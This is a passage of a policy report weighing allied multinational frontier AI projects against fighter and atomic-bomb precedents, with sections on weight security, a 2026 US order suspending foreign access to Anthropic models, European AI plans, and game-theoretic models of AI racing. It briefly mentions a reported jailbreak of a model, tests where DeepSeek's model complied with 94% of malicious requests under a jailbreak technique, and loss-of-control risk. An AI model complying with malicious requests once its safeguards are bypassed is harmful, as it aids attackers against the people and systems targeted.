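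The third row is included because the proposal leaves unclear whether countries in good standing can vote. MacAskill ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and countries in good standing need not be members. If their 10% carries no votes, Washington keeps two thirds of the votes until other countries have bought more than 11 of the 23 percentage points.

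In MacAskill's main proposal, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore need five allies, and any four founders could block a decision. This rule does the most to restrain Washington, but the treaty text in the appendix leaves it out and requires only two thirds of the vote share for a major decision. The appendix also omits the shutdown switches and the plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founders. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress, so the omissions may be oversights. But if governments signed the text as it stands and companies bought the outside share, the United States could amend the treaty alone.

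With the founders' rule restored, MacAskill's design falls between the two fighter programmes. A Eurofighter partner can block a major decision alone, an F-35 partner cannot block one at all, and under MacAskill's design four allies could block one together. But if one founder could use the switches without the others' consent, a government that objected to a partner's war could shut down the model that the partner was fighting with. Germany held up a British fighter sale for about five years, but it could not switch off the Typhoons that Britain already had.

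### A project without the United States or China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* compares four ways for a mid-sized country to obtain frontier AI. It can buy access to closed foreign models, whose owners may restrict or end the service. It can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, but these trail the leading models and their licences may prohibit military use, as the licence for Meta's Llama largely does. It can back a national company, which is expensive and duplicates its neighbours' work. Or it can join a partnership, the only option the researchers rate well on capability, sovereignty and cost. Like those in Belfield's table, these ratings are judgements by people who favour the top-rated option.

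The partnership would concentrate its work at a few core sites, fewer than it has members. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff. Appointed managers would run it with considerable freedom under government supervision, to avoid the slow consensus-seeking that held back earlier joint programmes. The researchers leave the founders to choose between licensing the model to members, running it centrally and releasing it openly. They also leave the voting rules open, so it is hard to tell whether their project would avoid delays like the Eurofighter's.

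Supporters of the partnership point to real resources in computing and talent. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to come home.

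The plan also depends on members being able to keep buying advanced chips, many of them from American companies. The United States would therefore have some power over the partnership even if it were not a member. An export ban would take effect slowly, rather like withholding F-35 spare parts. The partnership would keep its existing chips and models but find it much harder to build the next generation.

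### Companies already spend more than the alliance would

Sharing costs is the oldest reason for joint weapons programmes and the first advantage on Belfield's list. In 2024 he thought the largest companies might be able to build a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but only by "betting the company". Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have since planned a total of about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is more than the Pentagon expects to spend over several decades on developing and buying its entire F-35 fleet. Only part of the money goes on training frontier models, but spending on this scale weakens the argument that Washington needs its allies' money.

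The same figure also raises the cost of keeping up for an independent group of mid-sized countries. The Oxford-led researchers projected in 2025 that a leading training run would cost about $6.6 billion by 2028 and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. They extrapolated from past trends and quoted a warning that this method has significant limitations. The European Union's commitments of just over €20 billion would cover roughly one such cluster, with little left to run or replace it. The researchers argue that the partnership need not match American spending, because DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the leading models with much less. That answer is reasonable for a project that wants independence, but less reassuring for one that wants to stay level with China.

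An allied AI project would also start from a different position, because AI companies already sell capable models to civilian customers around the world. Stealth fighters have no civilian market, so most F-35 partners had to join a government programme or buy from one. A defence ministry can rent an AI model without waiting for a treaty, so it would probably judge an allied project by how much more control the project gave it.

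### A model can be copied

Each new F-35A costs $78 million in 2012 prices, whereas a second copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the same Oxford-led plan, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. The members could split the one-off cost of training, then each pay for the computers that run the model in their own country. This suits a joint project well, because joint fighter programmes save most by sharing fixed development costs. The members would also avoid the Eurofighter's duplicated assembly lines, though they might argue just as hard over who gets the data centres.

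A member of an AI project could have much more or much less control than an F-35 partner, whose jets would decline slowly after a cut-off. A member with a copy of the weights and enough chips of its own could keep running the model after a quarrel, whatever the other members decided, but one with only hosted access could lose the model within hours.

The lead nation has a stronger reason to withhold model weights than it had to withhold aircraft, because it cannot take weights back once it has shared them. When Washington removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, Turkey did not get the jets it had planned to buy. If Turkey had instead been in an AI project and already held the weights, Washington could have refused it the next version but could not have stopped it using the current one. A rival that stole the weights would also have a complete working model, whereas one that captured an F-35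 would still have to learn how to build more.

The F-35 programme's graded levels offer a compromise. They gave Britain wider rights to technical data than the Level III partners had. An AI project could likewise send weights to a few members that had paid the most and met the strictest security rules, and give hosted access to the rest. These members would depend on the host for as long as they used the model, and they would probably include most of the countries that could not build a frontier model alone.

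### Seven weeks in the lead

A copy of the weights also loses its value quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. Since February 2024 the leader has changed 17 times, and the typical leader has led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. By comparison, the Eurofighter partners have a suggested 40 working days, or eight weeks, to agree on an upgrade, and they often take longer.

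Much of this turnover is between American companies, and an alliance would care more about its lead over China, which has recently been about five months on the same index. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Epoch AI found that models anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If an alliance spent six months negotiating its next training run, its shared model could end up no better than one its rivals could download for free.

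A fighter programme keeps one design for decades. The United States set the F-35's first cost baseline in 2001 and finished the original development programme in March 2024. AI developers train new models far more often, and Epoch AI calculates that a training run longer than about nine months is not worthwhile. Old models also become easy to reproduce. By December 2025, a Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month (Lee 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

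An AI project would need a standing budget and managers who could start a new training run without seeking approval from every member's parliament. Belfield's plan for a fresh decision on each generation protects members from a huge early commitment, but each decision could also cause delay. The F-35's main upgrade is running about five years late, though pilots can still fly the older version while they wait. A five-year delay would put an AI project many generations behind.

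AI models become dated within months, which makes some disputes less serious. If a member left with the current weights, the others would have less to fear, and the member would get less for its money.

### Training cannot be divided like an airframe

Fokker could develop doors for the F-35 without seeing the rest of the aircraft's secrets. AI training is harder to divide this way, because sites sharing a large run usually train copies of the whole model, not separate components. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes this method, called data parallelism. The copies train at the same time, each on a different part of the data, and each adjusts its own weights. They then synchronise, so that every copy benefits from what the others have learned.

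Distance makes synchronising harder, though recent work has reduced the problem. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The sites exchanged updates less often than in conventional training. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% across a set of tests, against 64.4% for the conventional method. At frontier scale there is only analysis. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds it technically feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt run over sites near 23 American gas power plants, joined by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable. Both cases involve a single country. Training over the ordinary internet is much further behind. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, the largest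 models trained that way used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier ones.

An alliance with good network links could probably split one training run across several countries, so MacAskill's plan to put half the computing outside the United States is not technically absurd. His plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founders would protect the model in storage. But in data-parallel training every site works with a complete copy, so each host country would have the whole model on its territory, and protection would depend on chips that could hide the weights from the people operating them. MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible".

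Members could still divide the work around the training run. They could supply electricity, clean and label data, test the model for dangers, or adapt it for their own languages and armed forces. These jobs are useful, but a government that had hoped for something like a final assembly line may find them hard to justify to its voters.

### Security beyond what AUKUS requires

The number of members that receive a copy of the weights may depend on how well they can protect them. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND. He wrote that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against a determined state requires the fourth or fifth level. Staff might have to work in windowless secure rooms, leave their phones outside, answer questions about their finances and private lives, and ask permission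 to attend a conference abroad. Belfield expects this to slow research and drive some people away.

MacAskill cites AUKUS and the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as evidence that Washington can trust its allies with secrets. These are the strongest precedents available, but the AUKUS partners have publicly shared only AI models that do narrow jobs, and they were still discussing differences in security clearances and cybersecurity standards in July 2026. An AI project would need common rules among more countries. MacAskill adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany to the Five Eyes as founders because the chip supply chain runs through them, but they have no record of sharing secrets at that level.

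Strict security also makes it harder for the project to recruit the talent it needs. Many government facilities admit only citizens, and some require staff to have been born in the country. A project that drew researchers from nine nations could not use those rules and would have to rely on each government to vet its own people. American officials have a well-known reason to hesitate to do so, since Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship.

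Frontier model weights would also be an obvious candidate for the list of technologies excluded from the AUKUS licence exemption. The average wait for a licence is 16.6 days, which hardly matters for a part that will spend thirty years in an aircraft. But if every new version of a model needed a licence, the wait would take up about a third of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead.

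## Would members stop pursuing military AI of their own?

The smaller members of an allied AI project would probably leave frontier models to the project, because they could not build one alone. Large allies would do the same only if they held the models' weights and could count on getting the next version. The lead state has the least reason to stop, since its own companies already build the best models. These expectations follow from the three parts of the military motive: having the capability, controlling its use and not falling behind. They also fit how allies behaved when they shared atomic research and fighter aircraft, and when Washington briefly cut them off from the strongest American AI in 2026.

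### What each member would still lack

The United States has the least need for an allied project. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American agencies, including the National Security Agency, have tested Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defence and digital espionage. Every extra copy of a model's weights would give a rival another chance to steal them, so Washington has a reason to keep a better model at home.

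The United States kept the F-22 fighter for itself and sold its allies the F-35. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, reprinted from The Economist, suggests that AI may follow the same pattern. The American government would keep the best models for cyber attack and military use for itself, allies would get the next best, and everyone else would get a weaker version. The article adds that even a small gap can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, because an attacker can break in if its newer model finds one more flaw than the defender's. An ally with the second-best model would have a real capability but could still feel unsafe.

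A large ally such as Britain, France or Germany has the companies and computers to build a respectable model, though not the best one. It would join to get a more capable model and would worry most about control. A small ally such as Estonia or Denmark would gain a capability it could not otherwise have. It would lack control too, but it could not build a frontier model of its own to control.

The table names the part of the motive that each kind of project would most likely leave unmet.

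| Kind of project | Lead state | Large ally | Small ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-nation partnership with hosted access | None | Control | Control |
| Lead-nation partnership that gives the biggest contributors the weights | Not falling behind, if a copy leaks | Control over the next version | Control |
| Consortium that must agree on military use | Control | Control | Control |
| Partnership of mid-sized countries | Not a member | Not falling behind | Not falling behind |
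| Loose sharing, as in AUKUS Pillar II | None | Capability | Capability |

Where the table shows "None" for the United States, its own companies are meeting the need, so it would want them to continue their work. Control is the most common unmet need among allies, but a country pursues a national programme to meet such a need only if it can afford one.

### The atomic partnership, 1941 to 1958

The wartime work on the atomic bomb is the clearest case of a lead state closing a shared project. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years, but that it might cost more than Britain could afford. That October President Franklin Roosevelt suggested a joint effort. Winston Churchill took until December to reply, and the two programmes stayed separate. The British doubted American security, although a Soviet agent in London had already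 passed the committee's report to Moscow. They also feared, but did not tell the Americans, that the United States might retreat into isolation after the war and leave Britain to fight the Soviet Union alone.

Once the United States entered the war, it spent on a scale that Britain could not match, and Britain needed the partnership more than the Americans did. Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. The two countries pooled their work and promised not to pass information to other countries, use the bomb against each other, or use it against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain also accepted an American veto over its post-war industrial and commercial uses of nuclear energy. A joint committee ran the project, and Canada had a representative on it.

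On paper, this gave Britain more control than any F-35 partner has had. The United States needed British consent to use the bomb against Japan, and Britain gave it in July 1945. In a second document, from September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed to continue cooperating after the war.

Both agreements were secret, and most members of Congress did not know about them. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which put nuclear development under civilian control and restricted access to nuclear data so tightly that it ended technical cooperation with Britain and Canada. The Senate approved the bill by unanimous consent and the House by 265 votes to 79, and President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August.

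In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided that Britain would build its own atomic bomb. A year later a looser arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement. It allowed a limited exchange of technical information and ended Britain's formal say over American use of the bomb.

Britain hoped that its first atomic test, in October 1952, would persuade the Americans to resume full cooperation, but it did not. The following month the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which put Britain several years behind again. Britain also produced bombs slowly and had only ten in stock in 1955 and fourteen in 1956. As a stopgap, the United States supplied the RAF with American bombs from 1957, but American personnel kept custody of them. This meant the United States could withhold the bombs, just as the host of an AI model can withhold access to it.

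The British cabinet approved a hydrogen bomb in July 1954, and Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear design in November 1957. In July 1958 Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which lets them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, called the agreement "the Great Prize".

Twelve years passed between the McMahon Act and the new agreement, and Britain regained access only after showing that it could build the weapons itself. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also contributed, because it alarmed Washington and made it readier to work with allies. Still, a large ally could reasonably conclude that a lead state shares most with partners that have capabilities of their own.

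Canada, like Britain, took part in the Manhattan Project and lost access to American nuclear information under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but only Britain went on to build a bomb. Canada is the better precedent for a small member of an AI project, because its case shows that an excluded ally does not always start its own programme.

The episode also suggests that an agreement signed by leaders would not be enough for an allied AI project, because the lead state's legislature could override it. Partners would therefore want Congress to approve the terms. British scientists brought experience home from the Manhattan Project, and researchers lent to an allied AI project could likewise return able to run a national one. Unlike Britain, however, an AI partner could not wait twelve years for cooperation to resume, because the leading model changes every few weeks.

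### Allies that stopped building fighters

Other allies have given up their own weapons programmes in favour of American or shared weapons. Canada cancelled the Avro Arrow, a supersonic interceptor, in 1959 and soon equipped its squadrons with American Voodoos. Israel, a close partner of the United States without a defence treaty, cancelled its Lavi fighter in 1987 after American pressure and bought more F-16s. Most F-35 partners have no fighter project of their own.

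Even countries that prize independence buy some military technology from abroad. Belfield points out that British nuclear submarines once carried American Polaris missiles and now carry American Trident missiles. France, which left the Eurofighter project and built the Rafale, launches aircraft from its carrier with an American-made steam catapult.

These cases show that allies can accept less than full control for decades. They are weaker evidence that a shared project makes a country give up its own. Canada cancelled the Arrow largely because of its cost, and had no joint fighter ready to replace it. A small country that buys F-35s might never have designed its own fighter, even without the F-35 programme.

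The larger countries also tended to keep the part they considered most important. Britain buys the Trident missile but builds its own warheads. Israel gave up designing its own fighter and later negotiated changes to the F-35's software. In AI, members might similarly accept a shared general-purpose model but keep the military training data, the adapted versions and the computers that run them at home. That would give them much of the control they want without a second frontier project, but only if they have the model's weights.

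In June 2026 allies learned that they could lose an AI model far faster than a fleet of aircraft.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for all its customers to comply.

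The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique it had reviewed found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules.

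Three days after the cut-off, allied leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed letting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the strongest American models to defend themselves against cyber attacks (The Straits Times, *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*). President Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might stop at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

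The terms that followed were generous in some ways, but access remained insecure. When the order ended, Anthropic resumed Project Glasswing, which was to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which reprints an Axios report. The European Union could use another American cyber model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, while it negotiated for Mythos. Before the order, organisations in sectors such as health care, power and water had used Mythos to scan their own systems for weaknesses. This is useful for defence, but it gives an ally much less than a model its armed forces could use as they choose.

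By mid-July the White House was also deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). Britain was one of the first few countries allowed to evaluate Mythos, but by September its AI Security Institute was reportedly facing delays too.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks that Europeans have overreacted. He describes the order as a hasty response to the alleged jailbreak, made with the only legal tool the administration had. A government that wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, would have less self-destructive ways to do it than shutting down one of its own most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost the models too. But a defence planner also has to consider the effect.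 An army that depended on either model would have lost it that evening and gone without it for 18 days.

Reiners also reports that the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign and asked first for guaranteed access to advanced chips and models, but he did not get even an informal promise.

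NATO has been willing to depend on an American supplier. In 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operational command. The software combines battlefield data and uses AI to help staff find targets and plan. For a shared headquarters, speed and a common system may matter more than national control. A member can accept an American supplier for NATO's planning tools and still want its own model for national operations.

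### What allies are building for themselves

Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reported that the cut-off united European leaders in calling for their own frontier models. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, said that technology a country can use only with permission is a dependency, not a tool. He proposed bringing Anthropic's headquarters to the EU, which The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* dismissed as unrealistic.

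The most ambitious joint response so far is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The seven countries plan a consortium that would pool public computing and own a non-profit research laboratory, which is due to start work in 2027.

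Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have promised about €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering adding 100 million hours of AI chip time a year, enough to keep about 11,400 chips running constantly, which is fewer than half the number in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer.

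EFAI would not satisfy its members' military reasons for pursuing their own AI. It is a joint research laboratory, and its members have not agreed to build a frontier model for defence. It plans to study models of the physical world, new training methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. Its founders say they favour open science, but they have not settled how they will license results or model weights. If EFAI publishes its work, rivals can read it too. Its budget would also pay for only a small part of a leading training cluster.

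The EU's other plans are larger and just as civilian in emphasis. In July it invited bids for seven AI gigafactories, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). In November it announced a fund for AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies, with a target of €50 billion, according to WAM's *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026). The EU expects quantum technology to help with military communications and equipment but presents the fund mainly as a way to reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

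These plans may have little time. An EU envoy said Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026), and part of that period will have passed before EFAI's laboratory opens.

A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian developer Cohere, expects governments to work with American AI where they can and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so he has an interest in that outcome, but several governments are doing the same. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* described the problem in 2025 as a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that adopts foreign models gives their owners power over it, and one that avoids them may fall behind. Buying American models while funding local ones is a way to avoid choosing between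 the two.

### Fear of abandonment or wish for industry?

A defence project that gave allies dependable access could persuade them to stop building their own AI if they are doing so mainly because they fear abandonment. It could not persuade allies that mainly want industry or status, because a secure facility in the United States would create few companies or jobs in Warsaw or Paris.

The evidence from 2026 supports both explanations. Fear explains why the EU's first request in Washington was for a guarantee of access, and why calls for European models grew louder within days of the cut-off. But the gigafactory plan is older than the June order, and work on European AI continued after the order ended. Washington never offered a guarantee, so this does not prove that one would have failed.

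Leaders' public statements show an industrial motive. On the day of EFAI's launch, eight companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral AI and Siemens, agreed to collaborate on AI. The French presidency estimated that their projects could add up to €150 billion a year to the European economy by 2030–35, according to Mediafax's *Macron adună opt giganți industriali europeni într-o alianță pentru inteligența artificială*. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, wants the next breakthroughs to be made in Europe as well as used there (Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*). Neither claim depends on a fear of American abandonment, though governments with that fear might still prefer to talk about growth.

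Prestige is harder to separate from security. When senior British ministers considered the hydrogen bomb in 1954, they concluded that "we must maintain and strengthen our position as a world power". They wanted that position so that Britain could influence other governments, including an American one that had already cut off nuclear cooperation. They saw status partly as protection against being ignored. Many European leaders today may see a homegrown frontier model the same way.

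Fear therefore seems to explain the urgency of allied AI programmes better than their content. Guaranteed access would probably reduce the pressure to build a separate military model, particularly in smaller countries, but governments would not close laboratories that they also want for economic reasons. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, asked at the G7 for close coordination with Washington and said that Europe also needed to catch up, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Britain has taken the same approach to aircraft, flying the F-35 while it develops another fighter with Italy and Japan.

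Dada argues in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* that Europe should do both deliberately, backing its own developers and bargaining for access to American AI in case they fail. She proposes that governments invite American companies to build data centres in Europe in return for firm agreements on frontier AI, including for cyber defence and military use. Countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, would negotiate together.

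If members of an allied project kept strong national AI developers, even civilian ones, they would still have the means to build military AI of their own. The project could prevent this by limiting what members may train outside it, as MacAskill's draft treaty does, but members would then depend on the project completely. Large allies would be unlikely to accept that limit without a guarantee of access, which Washington refused the EU in 2026.

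## Would two blocs race harder than separate states?

Two blocs would probably spend less on a race than four states that all competed with one another. But the United States does not compete with Britain or Japan for military AI the way it competes with China, so an allied AI project would not end a race among the allies. It would combine the efforts of states that are already on the same side, and simple mathematical models of competition predict that they would then spend more. The rival's response would depend largely on how much worse it expected defeat to be once its opponents had combined.

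### The case for a coalition with a lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for a coalition in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente" in which democracies would secure their supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. Amodei expected adversaries to become so isolated that they would rather accept the offer than keep competing. Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety research group at MIT, attacks the proposal in *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

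Supporters of this strategy want a lead for its military value, but also because a developer that is well ahead can stop to test a model without losing its place. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, American ones will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. The company also thinks that safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large lead. It believes the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

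As evidence of the danger, Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites American government tests in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they are weak evidence that a long lead would make American developers careful, because a lead lets a developer slow down without giving it any particular reason to. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies for customers, so it would gain from the policies it recommends.

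### Amodei's position in 2026

In the first half of 2026 Amodei continued to support the coalition but proposed more limits on its members. That January he wrote that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He worried about tools such as fully autonomous weapon swarms and AI-powered mass surveillance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he still considered China the country most likely to overtake the United States, but named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

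In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further and called for binding rules. Independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei compared this to aircraft regulation and said stricter measures might be needed if the most powerful systems came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material. His foreign policy stayed closer to the entente of 2024. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted democracies to share supply chains, deny adversaries access and tighten controls on chip exports.

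Binding tests partly solve the problem of motive, since a law can make a leading developer use its lead for safety work. But a lead is harder to use this way in a contest with no end, because a leader that uses six months of its lead for caution has to win them back. In 2024 Amodei hoped that adversaries would eventually give up competing. Anthropic now describes a continuing contest for advantage and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

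### Does racing defeat itself?

Tegmark calls the entente a "suicide race". He expects both sides to lose if either builds AGI, unlike in an arms race, where the winner is better off than the loser. This is because he thinks developers will learn to build AGI before they learn to control it. He also argues that a Western race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, and that both sides would neglect safety as they raced.

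His alternative is "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for these tools in its own interest, and AGI would have to wait until its developers could show that it was safe. He points out that today's military AI consists of tools, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons. If he is right, an alliance could satisfy much of the military motive without racing to AGI. The AUKUS trials, with their narrow models for finding submarines and other targets, may be an example.

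The main disagreement, as a reader commented under Tegmark's essay, is over which disaster is more likely. People who think it is loss of control will want both sides to stop, while those who think it is permanent authoritarian rule will want the democracies to win. Amodei takes both dangers seriously, so he and Tegmark differ mostly over how likely each one is and whether developers can solve the control problem in time.

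Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to avoid that disagreement by accepting the assumptions of those who want to race. They suppose that artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A rival would then see a project to build it as a threat to its existence. The rival would keep up if its spies could steal the project's work, and otherwise might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A rival that expected to win might not attack, but it would expect this only in a close race, which would leave no spare time for safety.

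This is a serious problem for the argument that a lead gives the coalition time for caution, because the same lead gives the rival a reason to attack. The problem is smaller if AI does not bring a decisive advantage, because a government has much less reason to bomb a data centre if coming second would be damaging but survivable.

Katzke and Futerman also explain why a state might race despite the danger. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers losing control and falling under Chinese power equally bad, it will build, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. If American restraint led China to hold back too, and the chance of China building superintelligence fell below 10%, the same government would do better to wait.

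Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs in the game used to argue for racing. They lower the payoff for racing alone, because a winner may not be able to dominate the others, and the payoff when both sides race, because of the risk of catastrophe. The table compares their revision with the original game and with Katzke and Futerman's. The last column is calculated from the payoffs.

| Game | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | When is holding back better? |
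|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Never |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Never, and equally good only if the rival is certain to hold back |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | If the chance that the rival holds back is above 1 in 9 |

With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised numbers, racing is as good as restraint against a rival that holds back and better against one that races. So although they write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, any doubt about whether the rival will hold back still favours racing. Their case for restraint has to rest on their other arguments, that racing makes the rival more likely to race and that cooperation has its own benefits.

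Katzke and Futerman call their game a trust dilemma, because each state prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back. Their numbers fit this description if the column state's payoff comes first in each cell. The 1 in 9 threshold depends on the payoff they assign to mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back.

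It also matters whether China is already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research from 2025 that found no support for this in China's public statements or the available evidence on its investment. They add that in a real race companies would be unlikely to release so many of their best models openly. This evidence against a race has since weakened, because Anthropic reports that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models private, though they may be doing so to make money. Anthropic also says that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles, and that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips. This is evidence that China wants military AI and independence from American suppliers, but a government can want both without trying to reach AGI first.

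### Is the lead long enough?

The American lead over China was recently about five months on Epoch AI's index, much shorter than Anthropic wants. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be roughly two and a half to five times as long. Anthropic's own estimate of the current lead is "at least several months", which it calls uncertain. Openly released models trail the best closed ones by less than five months.

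Anthropic expects the United States to lengthen its lead mainly by restricting China's access to computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Despite this large gap in chips, Chinese models are only slightly behind American ones. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling and other loopholes in the export controls, and to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. If that is the whole explanation, stricter enforcement could lengthen the lead considerably. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite researchers who think that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. If they are right, even a very large advantage in chips might give the United States only a modest lead.

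This plan depends most on the coalition that controls chip exports, which does not require a shared AI project. A shared project could even shorten the lead if its members' copies of the model weights made the weights easier to steal.

A shared project could also help because no single company holds the lead over China. In an interview with ChinaTalk after DeepSeek's releases, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier, and one in China. Because the American companies keep overtaking one another, one that paused for five months might stay level with China but would fall behind its American competitors. A single project that replaced those companies at the frontier could pause for the full five months without that risk.

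The benefit would still depend on how the project used the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of AI development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

### What a contest model predicts

Economists use a contest model to study rivals that spend effort to win a prize. In the standard version, which the economist Gordon Tullock developed, each rival's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Suppose that *n* equal states compete for a prize worth *V*. If one state spends *x* and all of them together spend *X*, its expected gain is:

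*V* × *x*/*X* − *x*

Spending one more unit raises the expected prize by *V* × (*X* − *x*)/*X*². The state keeps spending until this gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit. Because the states are equal, each spends *X*/*n*, and solving for the total gives:

*X* = *V* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

In an example devised for this report, four states compete for a prize worth 100, first separately and then as two blocs of two. The numbers are not estimates of real budgets.

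| Arrangement | Who decides how much to spend | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | Each state | 75 |
| Two blocs competing for a single prize | Each bloc, as if it were one state | 50 |
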